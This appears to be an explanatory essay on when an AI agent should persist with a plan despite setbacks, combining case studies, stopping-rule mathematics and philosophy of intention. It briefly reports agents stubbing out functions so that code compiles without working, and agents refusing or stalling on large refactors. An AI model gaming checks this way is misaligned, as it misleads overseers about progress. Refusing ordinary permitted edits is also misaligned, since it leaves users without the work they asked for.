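# When an AI agent should persist with a plan despite short-term negative feedback

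## The decision to continue, revise or quit

An AI agent working on a long task sees results as it goes, and after each one it can continue with its plan, revise it or quit. The choice is hard because good plans often don't look good at first. The early steps use up time and resources before the benefit arrives, so an agent halfway through a sound plan may see the same errors as an agent whose plan has failed.

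*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that succeeded after early failures. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, set AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents, about 64 at a time at the peak, translated all the code before anyone tried to run it, and at that point none of it worked. Parts of the new code depended on one another in circles, and fixing that revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which are faults that prevent code from being turned into a running program. Once the program compiled, it crashed on starting. In the first full run of the test suite, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on 14 May, eleven days after the start, every test passed on every platform.

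The rewrite left a working program unable to run a single test for days before it recovered. When there were 16,000 errors, nobody knew whether it would succeed, and Sumner had not expected it to work when he began. His account is also weak evidence for patience in general, because he works for Anthropic, whose model Claude did the translating, and people write fewer blog posts about failed rewrites. The decision to continue has to be justified by what was known at the time, and Sumner had several good reasons. He had deliberately put off compiling until all the code existed, so he expected a large batch of errors, and sixty-four agents could work through them in parallel. His team's tests were written in a third language, so they could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. He also still had the old program if the attempt failed.

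### Terms

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a system that produces text, to choose actions such as running a command or editing a file. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and this cycle repeats many times. In two years, the length of time such agents can keep working grew from minutes to hours, according to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). An agent's plan is the course of action it intends to follow and where it expects that to lead. Feedback is whatever it learns from the results, such as an error message, a test score or a remark from the user.

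The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions. A reward is the score for one step. The return is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the task. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, given everything that has happened so far. Training changes the policy. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt at a task.

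Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. Take a plan that costs 1 point at each of five steps and earns 10 points at the sixth. With γ = 1 its return is 5. With γ = 0.9 the return is about 1.8, and with γ = 0.8 it falls just below zero, so an agent that can stop for nothing should now refuse a plan it would have accepted before. The plan is the same in all three cases. Reward that gives later steps little or no weight is myopic. Feedback is noisy when it is sometimes negative for a good plan and positive for a bad one.

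### Two ways to be wrong

Premature abandonment means dropping a plan that was still worth more than the best alternative, and futile continuation means keeping to a plan that was worth less than stopping or switching. Both definitions use the plan's worth at the time of the decision, given what the agent could know then, so a sensible gamble that fails is neither error.

Agents have many chances to abandon a refactoring task too early. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines refactoring as restructuring code without changing its external behaviour. One of its tasks requires coordinated changes to 244 files of NASA flight software. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), agents explicitly told to reorganise all of a large collection of programs sometimes gave up before finishing. Some ignored their own written plan or refused to edit anything. A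 possible reason for the refusals, according to the paper, is that the original code already passes every test and certain agents are trained with rewards only for correctness. Such an agent would gain little from an edit that might make the code fail.

More patience on its own makes an agent drop fewer good plans but keep more bad ones. Suppose a good plan produces a bad result at 60% of early checks and a bad plan at 90%, with each check independent of the others. An agent that quits when its first two checks are both bad will drop 36% of its good plans and keep 19% of its bad ones. If it instead quits only when all of its first five checks are bad, it will drop just 8% of the good plans but keep 41% of the bad ones. It can make better use of the same five checks by quitting when at least four are bad, which drops 34% of the good plans and keeps 8% of the bad ones. This rule makes fewer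 errors of both kinds than the two-check rule, but it requires more checks.

Real agents show something similar. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a small model to imitate a stronger one at a computer's command line. They varied how much of each recorded attempt the small model learned from, from roughly the first 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to the first 16,000. Repairs tend to come late in a record, so a model that learns only from the openings seldom sees one. On a task where an old Fortran program must fail to build before anyone can repair it, the model succeeded in two of eight attempts after training on the shortest records and seven of eight after training on the longest. However, going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others. In failed attempts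 at a web-scraping task, the agent trained on the longest records often had a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script.

Dang and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two successes in eight could be due to chance. On the scraping task, the number of successes also rises and falls as the records get longer (two, eight, three, five), which does not fit well with a steady shift from too little persistence to too much. The totals and the transcripts are better evidence for the trade-off than the score on any single task.

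### Comparing the future with the future

An agent should carry on when its continuation value exceeds the value of its best alternative. Continuation value is the expected future benefit of carrying on minus the expected future cost. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011), an economic study of sunk costs, gives a simple version. An investor has already paid $c_1$ to start a project and would have to pay $c_2$ to finish it. The finished project is worth $X$. Finishing yields $X - c_1 - c_2$ and stopping yields $-c_1$. Since $c_1$ is subtracted in both cases, it doesn't affect the choice, and the investor should finish if $c_2 \le X$.

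Money the investor has spent and cannot recover, $c_1$, is a sunk cost. A company that has put $30 million into a factory and needs $70 million more to complete it should finish if the factory will be worth $75 million, even though the project as a whole loses money. It should stop if the factory will be worth only $65 million.

In that model the only alternative is to quit, but an agent usually has others, including starting the same job over. Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger, another of its developers, used AI agents to move a program from Python to TypeScript. He ran the entire migration three times, revising the agents' rules between runs, and kept only the third run's output. When Sumner found the circular dependencies, he repaired the structure "instead of starting over". Both choices can pass the same test, because the main part of Krieger's port took 27 million tokens while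 Sumner's used billions, and what Krieger had learned from a discarded run survived in the revised rules.

Stopping halfway can create new problems. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports that his agent at first declined to change 160 interdependent files, saying that a partial implementation would leave the program inconsistent. It went ahead once he agreed to split the work into three consecutive stages. The decision to quit partway through a change like that has to account for the work of undoing what the agent has done.

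A bad result matters to the comparison only for what it implies about the future. An hour lost to a failed build is gone whether or not the agent continues, but the failure matters if it makes success less likely, or the remaining work longer, than the agent had thought. Roberts and Weitzman analyse projects that pay nothing until they are complete. Each stage costs money and also shifts and narrows the range of benefits the investor can expect at the end. An agent may therefore be right to start a plan and right to quit it three stages later, although working out exactly when to quit requires a mathematical model of stopping.

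### What past spending can reveal

An agent deciding whether to continue should disregard the effort it has already put in but count any usable work that effort produced. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents of a plant could organise, because nobody would stop it after that. They call the reasoning irrational and repeat that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". They are right about the money already spent, but a half-built plant may need far less money to complete than a new one, and that remaining cost belongs in the comparison. Similarly, an agent that has translated 900 of 1,000 files should take into account that only 100 remain, provided the 900 translations are good.

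Past spending can also inform the decision when an investor remembers what a project has cost but has forgotten why it seemed worthwhile. In this case, which Baliga and Ely study, a high starting cost may mean that the original forecast was good enough to justify the outlay, which favours finishing, or that everything about the project is expensive, which favours stopping. In their experiment, people who had all the figures in front of them leaned towards quitting after a high starting cost. People who had to remember the project's value were on average 20 to 30 percent more likely to finish when the starting cost had been large.

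A long-running agent can lose the reasons for its plan. When a task's history grows longer than the model can take in at once, the software around the model condenses it, and *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* notes that this silently erases state and constraints. An agent that finds nine hours of logged work but no record of the reasons for it can only guess what those hours imply about the plan. Recording the reasons beside the plan takes less effort than inferring them later from the time already spent.

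*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives further reasons why reacting to past spending can be rational, including reputation and limits on money and time. For example, an agent that has used seven of its eight hours cannot finish an alternative that takes three. These reasons still fit the test, because each changes a future cost, a future benefit or the set of alternatives. Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* dissents more radically, arguing that people may reasonably carry on because of what they have already put in, since they care about the story others could tell of their lives. That argument starts from people being social creatures, and it would need more work before it covered a coding agent.

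### Expected costs, surprises and instructions to stop

Negative feedback comes in three kinds: a setback the agent expected when it made the plan, an unexpected result that is evidence against the plan, and an instruction from a person to stop.

A predicted cost is weak evidence against a plan, because the agent would see it even if the plan were sound. After Abenhaïm's agent had written its code, it checked the code against the specification seventeen times. The first three checks led to 10, 12 and 9 corrections, and the fourth to 21. Later the number settled at 3 or 4, jumped to 10 at the fifteenth check, and was zero at the last two, which was the condition for stopping. Finding defects was the purpose of the checks, so 21 of them said little against the design. (This is one case, and Abenhaïm, who built the agent, also judged the result.)

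An agent can excuse early errors as expected only if it predicted beforehand roughly how many there would be, of what kind, and for how long. If it predicted only that things would get worse before they got better, any failure would fit the prediction. In the laboratory study *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, people who had received ambiguous feedback went on to put more money into a failing product, and having a standard for judging the feedback weakened this tendency. A forecast that the agent writes down before it starts can serve as such a standard.

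An agent should reconsider its plan after a surprise, which is a result it would not expect if the plan were sound. It may still decide to keep the plan. Sumner had reorganised the old code before translating it, to avoid circular dependencies, but this wasn't enough. That was evidence against the way he had divided up the program, but only weak evidence against translating it at all, so he changed how he divided it and continued the translation. Good results need the same scrutiny. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed errors without bringing the program any closer to working.

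When the person in charge tells an agent to stop, that settles whether the agent may continue, however likely the plan is to succeed. If the agent instead weighed the instruction as evidence about the plan, like a bad test result, it would obey when it already had doubts and override the person when it felt sure. An agent can feel sure because it has missed something the person has seen. The person may also be mistaken about the plan, in which case the agent can say so after it has stopped, but the decision remains the person's.

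Sumner's project contains a small example. About two minutes into the main translation run, the agents, which shared one copy of the files, began issuing version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. He had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, along with anything slow, and the run resumed without anyone having to persuade the agents that the commands were a bad idea. This change only limited how the agents did the task, though, and an order to abandon it entirely would be a harder test. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, uses only single-turn tasks and leaves for future work how an agent responds when a user overrides it partway through a task.

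## Mathematical models of when to stop

Unless someone orders it to stop, an agent has to judge when a run of bad results has gone on long enough. Economists and statisticians have solved simplified versions of this problem exactly. The solutions depend on quantities that a real agent would have to estimate, but they show which quantities matter and how much worse an agent does with the wrong rule.

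### A plan that pays late or never

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, someone repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how rewarding each one is. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a case with one safe option and one risky one. The article starts with a single agent, but most of it concerns groups whose members learn from each other's attempts. An earlier version (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) works through the single-agent case in full.

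At every moment the agent either works on a risky plan or takes a safe alternative that yields a reward of $s$ per unit of time. The plan is either good or bad, and the agent can't change which it is. A bad plan never yields a reward. A good one yields lump-sum rewards, called breakthroughs, which arrive at random at an average rate of $L$ per unit of time. Together they yield an average of $g$ per unit of time, which is more than $s$. A single breakthrough proves that the plan is good, but until one arrives, a good plan looks exactly like a bad one.

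Let $p$ be the probability, in the agent's view, that the plan is good. Over a short time $dt$, a good plan yields nothing with probability $1 - L\,dt$, and a bad plan yields nothing for certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the change in belief when no breakthrough comes:

$$dp = -L\,p(1-p)\,dt$$

The belief slides downwards until a breakthrough lifts it to 1. The odds, $p/(1-p)$, follow a simpler path, because they shrink at the constant rate $L$:

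$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-Lt}$$

A myopic agent compares only the immediate expected payoffs of the two options. The plan's expected payoff is $gp$, so the agent quits when $gp$ falls to $s$, which happens when its belief $p$ reaches $s/g$. It ignores the information it could gain from trying the plan and use later.

A far-sighted agent takes that into account. Suppose it is just about to quit and considers trying for one more moment. The extra moment costs $s - gp$, the safe pay it gives up minus what the plan is expected to bring in. With probability $Lp$ per unit of time, the extra moment produces a breakthrough, and the agent then earns $g$ instead of $s$ for ever. At a discount rate of $r$, where a payoff $t$ units ahead counts for $e^{-rt}$ of its value, that gain is worth $(g-s)/r$ today. If no breakthrough comes, the agent quits a moment later than it would have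 done and has lost nothing else. The cutoff $p^*$ is the belief at which cost and benefit are equal:

$$s - gp^* = Lp^*\,\frac{g-s}{r} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = \frac{s}{g + L(g-s)/r}$$

The extra term in the denominator is the value of information, and it always puts the far-sighted cutoff below the myopic one.

With $s = 1$, $g = 3$, $L = 0.1$, $r = 0.01$ and a starting belief of 0.5, the myopic cutoff is 1/3. Without a breakthrough, the belief falls to 1/3 after about 7 units of time, so the myopic agent abandons the half of good plans that have not produced anything by then. The far-sighted cutoff is 1/23, which the belief reaches after about 31 units. By then only one good plan in 22, about 4.5%, is still without a breakthrough.

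In exchange, the far-sighted agent spends 31 units of time on every bad plan instead of 7. Its average discounted payoff is still higher, at 1.83 per unit of time against the myopic agent's 1.5. An agent that never quits also gets 1.5, since half its plans yield 3 and the rest yield nothing. The myopic agent gains nothing from being able to quit because, at the moment it does so, the safe alternative is worth exactly as much as sticking with the plan for ever.

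How long the agent should hold out depends heavily on how much it discounts. With everything else as in the example:

| Discount rate $r$ | Cutoff belief | Quits after | Good plans abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 53 units | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 31 units | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 14 units | 25% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 8 units | 45% |
| Myopic | 0.33 | 7 units | 50% |

Cripps and colleagues call it a mistake whenever the agent drops a good plan, and note that such mistakes become rarer as the agent grows more patient or the expected reward rises. But whether the agent quit prematurely depends on what it could know at the time, so not every such mistake is premature abandonment. The far-sighted agent quits when it believes the plan has a 1/23 chance of being good. At that point the plan is worth no more than the safe alternative, so the agent is right to quit, and is unlucky if the plan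 was good. The myopic agent always quits prematurely, even on plans that would never have produced a reward, because it quits when the plan is still worth 1.48, compared with 1 for the safe alternative.

People tend to choose myopically in laboratory versions of the problem. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reviews these experiments. Hudja and Woods found that participants explored less than the theory predicts in the single-agent exponential bandit, and Meyer and Shi found a strong bias towards myopic choices in a related task.

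### Adding up noisy checks

In the exponential bandit, one good result proves that the plan is good, but most feedback is too noisy for that. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which combines evidence from many noisy results. After each result, the tester calculates a likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of that result if the plan is good by its probability if the plan is bad. The tester multiplies these ratios together as results come in, and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower threshold. Multiplying the agent's starting odds that the plan is good by the same product gives its current odds.

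Suppose good plans look bad on 70% of checks and bad plans on 90%. Each bad check then multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 7/9. If the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that its plan is good, eight bad checks in a row lower that probability to 0.12, and a ninth lowers it to 0.094. An agent that wants to be 90% sure the plan is bad before it quits must therefore continue through nine bad checks in a row.

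Suppose a good plan passes each check 30% of the time and a bad plan passes 10% of the time. An agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that its plan is good and quits once that belief drops below 0.1. It needs at least nine checks to quit. Getting rid of a bad plan takes about 20 checks on average, because a bad plan still passes one check in ten, and each pass triples the odds that the plan is good, which cancels more than four failures. The agent will also drop about one good plan in ten, however long it goes on checking, because the other good plans pass enough early checks to stay clear of the threshold.

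Most people seem to use a simpler rule. Hoelzemann and Klein report that in an experiment by Gans, Knox and Croson, the rules that best explained participants' choices had them switch after a fixed number of consecutive failures. With the numbers above, an agent that quits after nine failures in a row drops a bad plan after 16 checks on average, which is faster than Wald's method. But it also eventually drops every good plan, after 79 checks on average, because each success only resets the count, no matter how many successes came before. This hardly matters on a short task, but over hundreds of checks a good plan will almost certainly have nine failures in a row.

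How much an agent can learn from a bad result depends on the ratio between the rates at which good and bad plans fail. If good plans failed only 20% of checks and bad plans 90%, two failures would push the agent's belief that the plan is good below 0.1. If both failed 90%, the agent would learn nothing from even a thousand failures. An agent therefore needs to know how often good plans fail at this stage, and it cannot learn this from someone who has only watched plans fail.

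Wald's multiplication also requires the checks to be independent, given the quality of the plan. If nine test files fail because one library is missing, that is closer to one failed check than to nine. A coding agent that counts the failures separately will become far too confident that its plan is wrong. If it then installs the library and counts the nine passes separately, it will become too confident that the plan is right.

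### What a long wait implies

Sometimes the agent gets no checks and can only wait for a result. Whether a long wait is bad news then depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the result arrives in the next moment given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate falls over time, the result becomes less likely to arrive in the next moment the longer the agent waits, whereas a rising rate makes it more likely.

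McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested whether people can learn when to keep waiting and when to give up. They recruited 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall and gave each ten minutes at a laptop. Participants could wait an unknown time for 15 cents, or take 1 cent at any point and start a new wait.

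For half the participants, the delays were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. Someone who had waited 8 seconds was certain to be paid within 4 more, so it never made sense to quit. The other half faced a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are very long. A quarter of the delays lasted under 0.8 seconds, half under 3.6, and three quarters under 15.9, while the longest lasted up to 90. After waiting 3.6 seconds without being paid, a participant had an even chance of being paid within another 12.3 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds at the start.

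The best moment to quit follows from the earnings per second. If a participant always gives up after $t$ seconds, the expected earnings in dollars over the 600-second session are

$$600 \times \frac{0.15\,F_t + 0.01\,(1-F_t)}{\tau_t F_t + t\,(1-F_t) + 2}$$

where $F_t$ is the share of delays shorter than $t$, $\tau_t$ is the average length of those delays, and 2 is the pause in seconds between waits. With evenly spread delays, someone who always waits earns \$11.25. With heavy-tailed delays the same patience earns only about \$6, and someone who quits after about 2 seconds earns slightly more than \$11.25.

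Both groups adjusted in the right direction, and their behavior began to differ within about a minute. Over the first 11 seconds of a delay, the median participant was willing to wait 9.7 seconds when the delays were evenly spread and 3.3 seconds when they were heavy-tailed. The group with evenly spread delays earned a median of \$10.69, close to the maximum. The group with heavy-tailed delays earned \$7.29, not much more than someone who never gave up would have earned. When participants in this second group waited at least one second, they typically waited about 7 seconds, though 2 would have been best.

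McGuire and Kable suggest several reasons for the weaker result. With heavy-tailed delays, people can err by quitting too soon or too late, whereas with evenly spread delays they can only quit too soon. Participants may also have expected patience to be rewarded, or wanted to look consistent. Waiting too long is the opposite of the error in the bandit experiments, where people gave up exploring too early, so it would be wrong to conclude that people are generally too impatient or too stubborn.

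Later experiments support this finding. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, participants waited about 6.5 seconds longer when waiting increased their earnings than when it did not, even after experimenters had stressed them. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, people quit sooner when rewards came at a higher average rate. This is consistent with the earnings formula, because people give up more reward for each second they wait when the average rate is higher.

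The exponential bandit belongs with the heavy-tailed cases. If the agent knew that breakthroughs came at rate $L$, the hazard rate would be constant and the time already spent would carry no information about the remaining wait. But it doesn't know whether the rate is $L$ or zero, and the longer it waits without a breakthrough, the more likely zero becomes. McGuire and Kable point out that uncertainty about the rate produces a heavy tail in general.

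Many large projects, like Sumner's rewrite of Bun, cannot produce a working result until a long first stage is complete. Suppose the plan in the earlier example needs 20 units of preparation before any breakthrough is possible and then behaves as before. It is still worth starting, with a value of 1.50 against 1. The agent should still hold its original belief of 0.5 when the preparation ends, and it should quit only after 51 units. If it applies the exponential formula from the start, it will quit after 31. A good plan will have had only 11 units in which to succeed by then, so the agent will abandon about a third of its good plans instead of 4.5%.

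An agent can easily make this error when it borrows a time limit from a different kind of work. A limit that suits a search for a bug, where the answer could turn up at any moment, is too short for a migration with a long preparatory stage. The forecast an agent writes before starting should therefore include the earliest time a sound plan could show results.

### Keeping a loss-making project alive

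A project can be worth continuing at a loss even if the agent learns nothing from running it. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, and whose product sells at a randomly changing price. The firm's best policy is to enter when the price rises above one trigger and leave when it falls below a second, lower trigger. Between the two, it should stay as it is, active or idle. The entry trigger is above the firm's running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and the exit trigger is below the running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. In the paper's numerical solutions, the gap between the triggers is large even when the sunk costs are small.

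Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that real firms similarly stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses, and that the price can fall well below average variable cost without driving them out.

Quitting gives up an option. Suppose a mine costs 10 a month to run and a month's ore now sells for 8. Next month the price will move to either 14 or 2, with equal probability, and stay there for the eleven months the mine has left. The average forecast is 8 throughout, which implies a loss every month. If the owner keeps the mine open, he loses 2 now. He then earns 4 a month for eleven months if the price rises, and closes the mine if it falls. On average he gains $0.5 \times 44 - 2 = 20$. If he closes at once and reopens only when the price rises, at a cost of $c$, he gains an average of $0.5 \times (44 - c)$. Staying open is therefore better whenever reopening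 would cost more than 4.

What the owner originally paid to open the mine is a sunk cost and plays no part in the sum.

For a software agent, $c$ is the effort needed to resume the work later, including any change of plan along the way. An agent that has saved its files and recorded its reasons can easily resume a paused migration, so it has little to gain by continuing at a loss. An agent that would have to work out again how the code works has a stronger reason to continue.

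The argument depends on a real chance of recovery. The firm in the model knows how its price moves, and a low price can rise again by itself, but a flaw in a program's design will remain until someone fixes it. An agent that treats such a flaw as bad luck will find option value in almost any failing plan.

### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

In the exponential bandit, the agent knows $L$, $g$, $s$, $r$ and the share of plans that are good, but in practice it would have to estimate most of these. An agent working to raise a test score, for example, might judge the possible gain from its headroom, the gap between its best score so far and a score that others have reached. The share of good plans is probably the hardest to estimate, since it depends on the kind of task and on how well the agent plans.

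The table below uses the earlier example to show what happens when the agent's starting belief differs from the true share. The last two columns give the average discounted payoff per unit of time. The safe alternative has a payoff of 1.

| Starting belief | Quits after | Payoff if half of plans are good | Payoff if a tenth are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 units | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 31 units | 1.83 | 0.95 |
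| 0.9 | 53 units | 1.79 | 0.83 |

When half the plans are good, overconfidence reduces the agent's reward very little, while excessive doubt reduces it a good deal. When only a tenth are good, an agent that starts with a 0.5 probability that a plan is good would do better to try none of them. So a general instruction to be more persistent may help an agent that plans well and harm one that plans badly, even if both face the same tasks and rewards.

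An overconfident agent receives evidence against its belief as it works, but an agent that starts below the cutoff of 1/23 never tries the plan and so never finds out that it was wrong. An agent that quits also stops learning, so its belief stays where it is. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, study agents who also receive free background information about the risky option, such as published results from other research teams. These agents eventually learn the truth even if they always play safe. A coding agent that has dropped an approach could similarly benefit from reading about other people's results with it.

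The agent's estimate of its alternative matters just as much. If the safe option in the example actually yields 2 instead of 1, the agent should quit after 17 units. If it continues for 31, the last 14 are futile continuation.

Plans can also change while the agent works on them. Kudinova (2023) analyses a bandit in which the agent can invest effort in turning a bad option into a good one. Each failure still lowers the agent's belief that the option is good, but each investment may have repaired it, so the belief can level off instead of continuing to fall. The agent may then keep investing forever without success. This model resembles debugging more closely than the standard one does, and it implies that a long record of failure does not prove that an agent has been stubborn. It also makes the agent's estimate of its own ability to fix things crucial, because nothing in the model will make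 the agent stop if that estimate is too high.

The sharp cutoff also depends on the assumptions. *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025) considers an agent that divides its time between the two options in each period, where the first hours spent on the risky option are the most productive. The agent does best by giving the risky option less and less time but never dropping it entirely before a breakthrough. An agent that can run several copies of itself could do this by leaving one copy on a doubtful plan and moving the rest to other work.

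Often the alternative to a plan is another uncertain plan. Hoelzemann and Klein explain that Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 how to handle this case. The agent calculates a number, now called the Gittins index, for each plan separately and always works on the plan with the highest index. A plan's index is in effect the safe payoff that would make the agent indifferent between continuing with the plan and quitting to take that payoff.

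Suppose the agent in the example also has a second plan, identical to the first except that its chance of being good is 0.3. The agent should switch when its belief in the first plan falls to 0.3, after about 8 units, and then divide its time between the two plans. If the safe option is its only alternative, it should persist for 31 units. An agent that forgets the second plan will therefore stay with the first much too long, even if it judges the first correctly.

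The index method works only if switching between plans carries no penalty and the plans are independent, so that one plan's failure is not evidence about the others. But an agent's plans for the same task often share an assumption. If two proposed repairs for a crash rest on the same diagnosis, each failure of the first is also evidence against the second, and the agent may need to question the diagnosis before it tries either repair again.

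## Philosophical accounts of rational persistence

The agents in the stopping models work out at every moment whether to go on, without using any time or effort. People can't do this, because thinking takes time that they need for other things. Philosophers of action have therefore asked when someone may reasonably carry on without reopening the question, and how someone who does reopen it should treat bad news.

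### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. The first is that deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it beforehand. The second is that intentions help with coordination. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday can arrange for her husband to meet her, and can rule out an afternoon bus to the airport because she is seeing a friend then. She couldn't make these plans if she kept reconsidering whether to fly.

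Intentions therefore normally resist reconsideration, even when new information arrives. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. This gives her some reason to reconsider, but reconsidering takes time and effort, and other plans may depend on the decision. If the benefit of switching would not make up for the burden of reconsidering, she does better to keep her plan, even though she would have chosen the concert had she started from scratch.

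People can't work out whether to reconsider a plan every time something surprises them, so Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits that determine which surprises make them reconsider. Such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on what the person rationally wants is good enough. When the habit is reasonable, so is keeping a plan because of it.

For example, suppose a long project brings twenty surprises, and reconsidering the plan takes half an hour each time. Only one surprise would lead to a change, which would save four hours. Someone who always reconsiders spends ten hours to save four, and would do better never to reconsider. Reconsidering only after the five most serious surprises would be better still, provided the one that would change the plan is among them.

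Stable habits also make it easier to justify the sacrifices a plan demands at the start, as when a writer knows that she won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to rethink her book.

Bratman's argument resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences, and it faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against that view. Smart asked why someone who adopts a rule for its good consequences should follow it when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman answers by limiting when people may rely on habit to decide whether to reconsider a plan. Someone must reconsider if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment. She must also reconsider if she comes to believe that she cannot carry out her plan.

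Edward McClennen holds that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it would be better at the time. In one example, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, truly intends to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, before it is time to drink. McClennen argues that a rational person would intend to drink and then do so, since only someone who sticks to such plans could win the money. Bratman replies that by the afternoon the person has nothing to gain from drinking. He conjectures, though, that McClennen's approach might suit the designers of an artificial planner, who can choose whichever general strategy works best in the long run. Researchers have since compared such strategies in simulated agents. A planner that followed McClennen's approach could, however, keep to a plan even when it was obviously wrong.

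People also drop plans without reconsidering them. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) proposes a separate norm, plasticity, that applies mainly to these cases.

### Resolutions and temptation

Sometimes people abandon a plan because of a temptation, without having learned anything new. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton concentrates on resolutions, which are intentions that someone forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. He distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best, although philosophers have traditionally equated the two. He defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to resist. A man who thinks he should give up meat but keeps eating it is akratic, even if he has never intended to stop.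 He is weak-willed only if he has resolved to stop and keeps giving in.

Revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, may find after a day that the thirst is far worse than she imagined, and it would be stubborn of her to hold out. It also isn't weak to drop a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if that conviction is unreasonable. Holton adds that the new belief must not be a rationalisation produced by the temptation. A runner who resolved in June to train every morning, and concludes one icy day in January that cold air is unhealthy, should ask whether she would have thought so in June.

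Holton asks how a resolution can make it reasonable to refuse something that would otherwise be fine. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to quit soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. It seems reasonable for her to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but to smoke it if she has resolved to stop next week. Yet people cannot generally create a reason to do something just by deciding to. Breaking the resolution might weaken her willpower, but Holton doubts that this will always outweigh the pleasure of smoking. He conjectures that willpower works by blocking reconsideration, so he looks for a better answer in the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it.

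Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires, citing experiments in which people who had resisted chocolate later gave up sooner on puzzles. The puzzles were insoluble, so giving up early was hardly a mistake. A later attempt by several laboratories to replicate this kind of effect also cast doubt on it. Holton's distinction between weakness and reasonable revision doesn't depend on these experiments, but he changed his mind about whether it matches ordinary usage. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which he co-wrote, reports further experiments and concludes that the everyday notion is looser and that several factors affect when people apply it.

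### Grit and lost confidence

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019), in *Grit*, suggest that people who quit for good have often stopped believing that further effort would succeed. For example, a graduate student might leave academia after a series of journal rejections, or an athlete might turn to coaching after injuring her hamstring yet again. Temptation doesn't explain these decisions, because frustration might disrupt a day's work but usually passes, and they could then return to their goals. If Morton and Paul are right, grit, the capacity to persevere through setbacks, depends partly on how someone responds to evidence.

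Men usually outscore women on spatial reasoning tests. In an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, the gap effectively vanished when everyone had to answer every question, which suggests that low confidence had led some people to give up on questions they could have answered.

Losing confidence can be sensible. Most successful novelists first receive many rejections, but so do far more people who never succeed. Each rejection is therefore evidence that a writer will fail. Someone who weighs only the values and probabilities of outcomes should then quit as soon as another option looks better. Morton and Paul object that such a person could finish a difficult long-term project only by luck, because most such projects go through periods when their prospects look poor.

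The far-sighted agent in the bandit model is an exception, since it compares expected values and still persists through long stretches without success. But it knows how often good plans succeed, whereas a student with two rejections does not and may quit too soon if she overestimates how strongly they count against her plan.

Morton and Paul think someone whose work is rejected should take the rejections into account. If she refused to reconsider, she would miss the point at which she ought to quit. Even if she knew from the start that the work would be hard, she still has to find out how hard it is and in what ways.

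Their solution uses what they call an evidential threshold, which is how compelling the evidence must be before someone revises a belief. A student who has not yet chosen a subject may reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade, if physics and political science are just as attractive. But once she has committed to physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she lacks the ability. Her commitment has raised her threshold above an impartial observer's.

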